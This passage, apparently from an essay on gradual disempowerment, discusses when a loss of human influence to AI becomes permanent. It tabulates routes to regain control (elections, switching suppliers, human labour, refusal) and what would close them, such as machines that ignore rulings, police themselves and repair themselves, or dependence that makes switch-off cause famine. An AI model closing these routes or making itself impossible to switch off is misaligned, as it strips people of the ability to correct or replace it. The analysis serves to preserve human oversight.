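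I find this convincing about what AI could do for individuals, but the advice helps much less if everyone gets it from the same source. If a million voters' advisers share a blind spot, the voters may all understand the budget better than before and still miss the same clause. Knowing how the budget had cheated her also would not help the fitter much if no election could change it. Advisers would strengthen the public's control if people could choose between independent ones, test them against known answers and act on what they learned.

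### When a loss of influence would be permanent

Spain held no free national election between 1936 and 1977. Its people lost most of their political influence for those four decades, but the loss wasn't permanent. The dictator, Francisco Franco, eventually died, and Spaniards still did the work of the ministries, the army and the factories.

Sienicki and Sienicki call a loss of influence permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, handing nearly all decisions to AI does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may still have the right to take decisions back, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

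| Way to regain influence | What keeps it open | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and courts | Machines that carry out rulings against their own operators | Operators who can safely ignore the result |
| Switching to another AI system | Independent suppliers | One group that controls every supplier |
| Going back to human work | People with the skills, and enough food to last the change | Lost skills and short supplies |
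| Refusal or revolt | Police and technicians who can say no | Machines that do the policing and repair themselves |

Even if everybody wants to take one of these routes, the harm caused by going back can rule it out. Suppose AI systems run all the farms, the country has food for three months, and people would need two years to learn to farm without AI. Switching the systems off would cause a famine, so nobody would do it. With two years of food stored, or a second set of systems under different control, people could still switch them off. A government could find out how dependent it was by running a ministry or a region without AI for a week each year, much as a hospital tests its emergency generator.

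A ruler with obedient machines could close several routes at once, and they might stay closed after his death if the machines kept enforcing his rules. Gradual disempowerment would probably close them one at a time, which gives people longer to notice but no single event to resist. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could permanently lose their influence and still survive and prosper. In such a world, the fitter's grandchildren might live comfortably on their payments for a hundred years, but they would have no way to restore the payments if they stopped.
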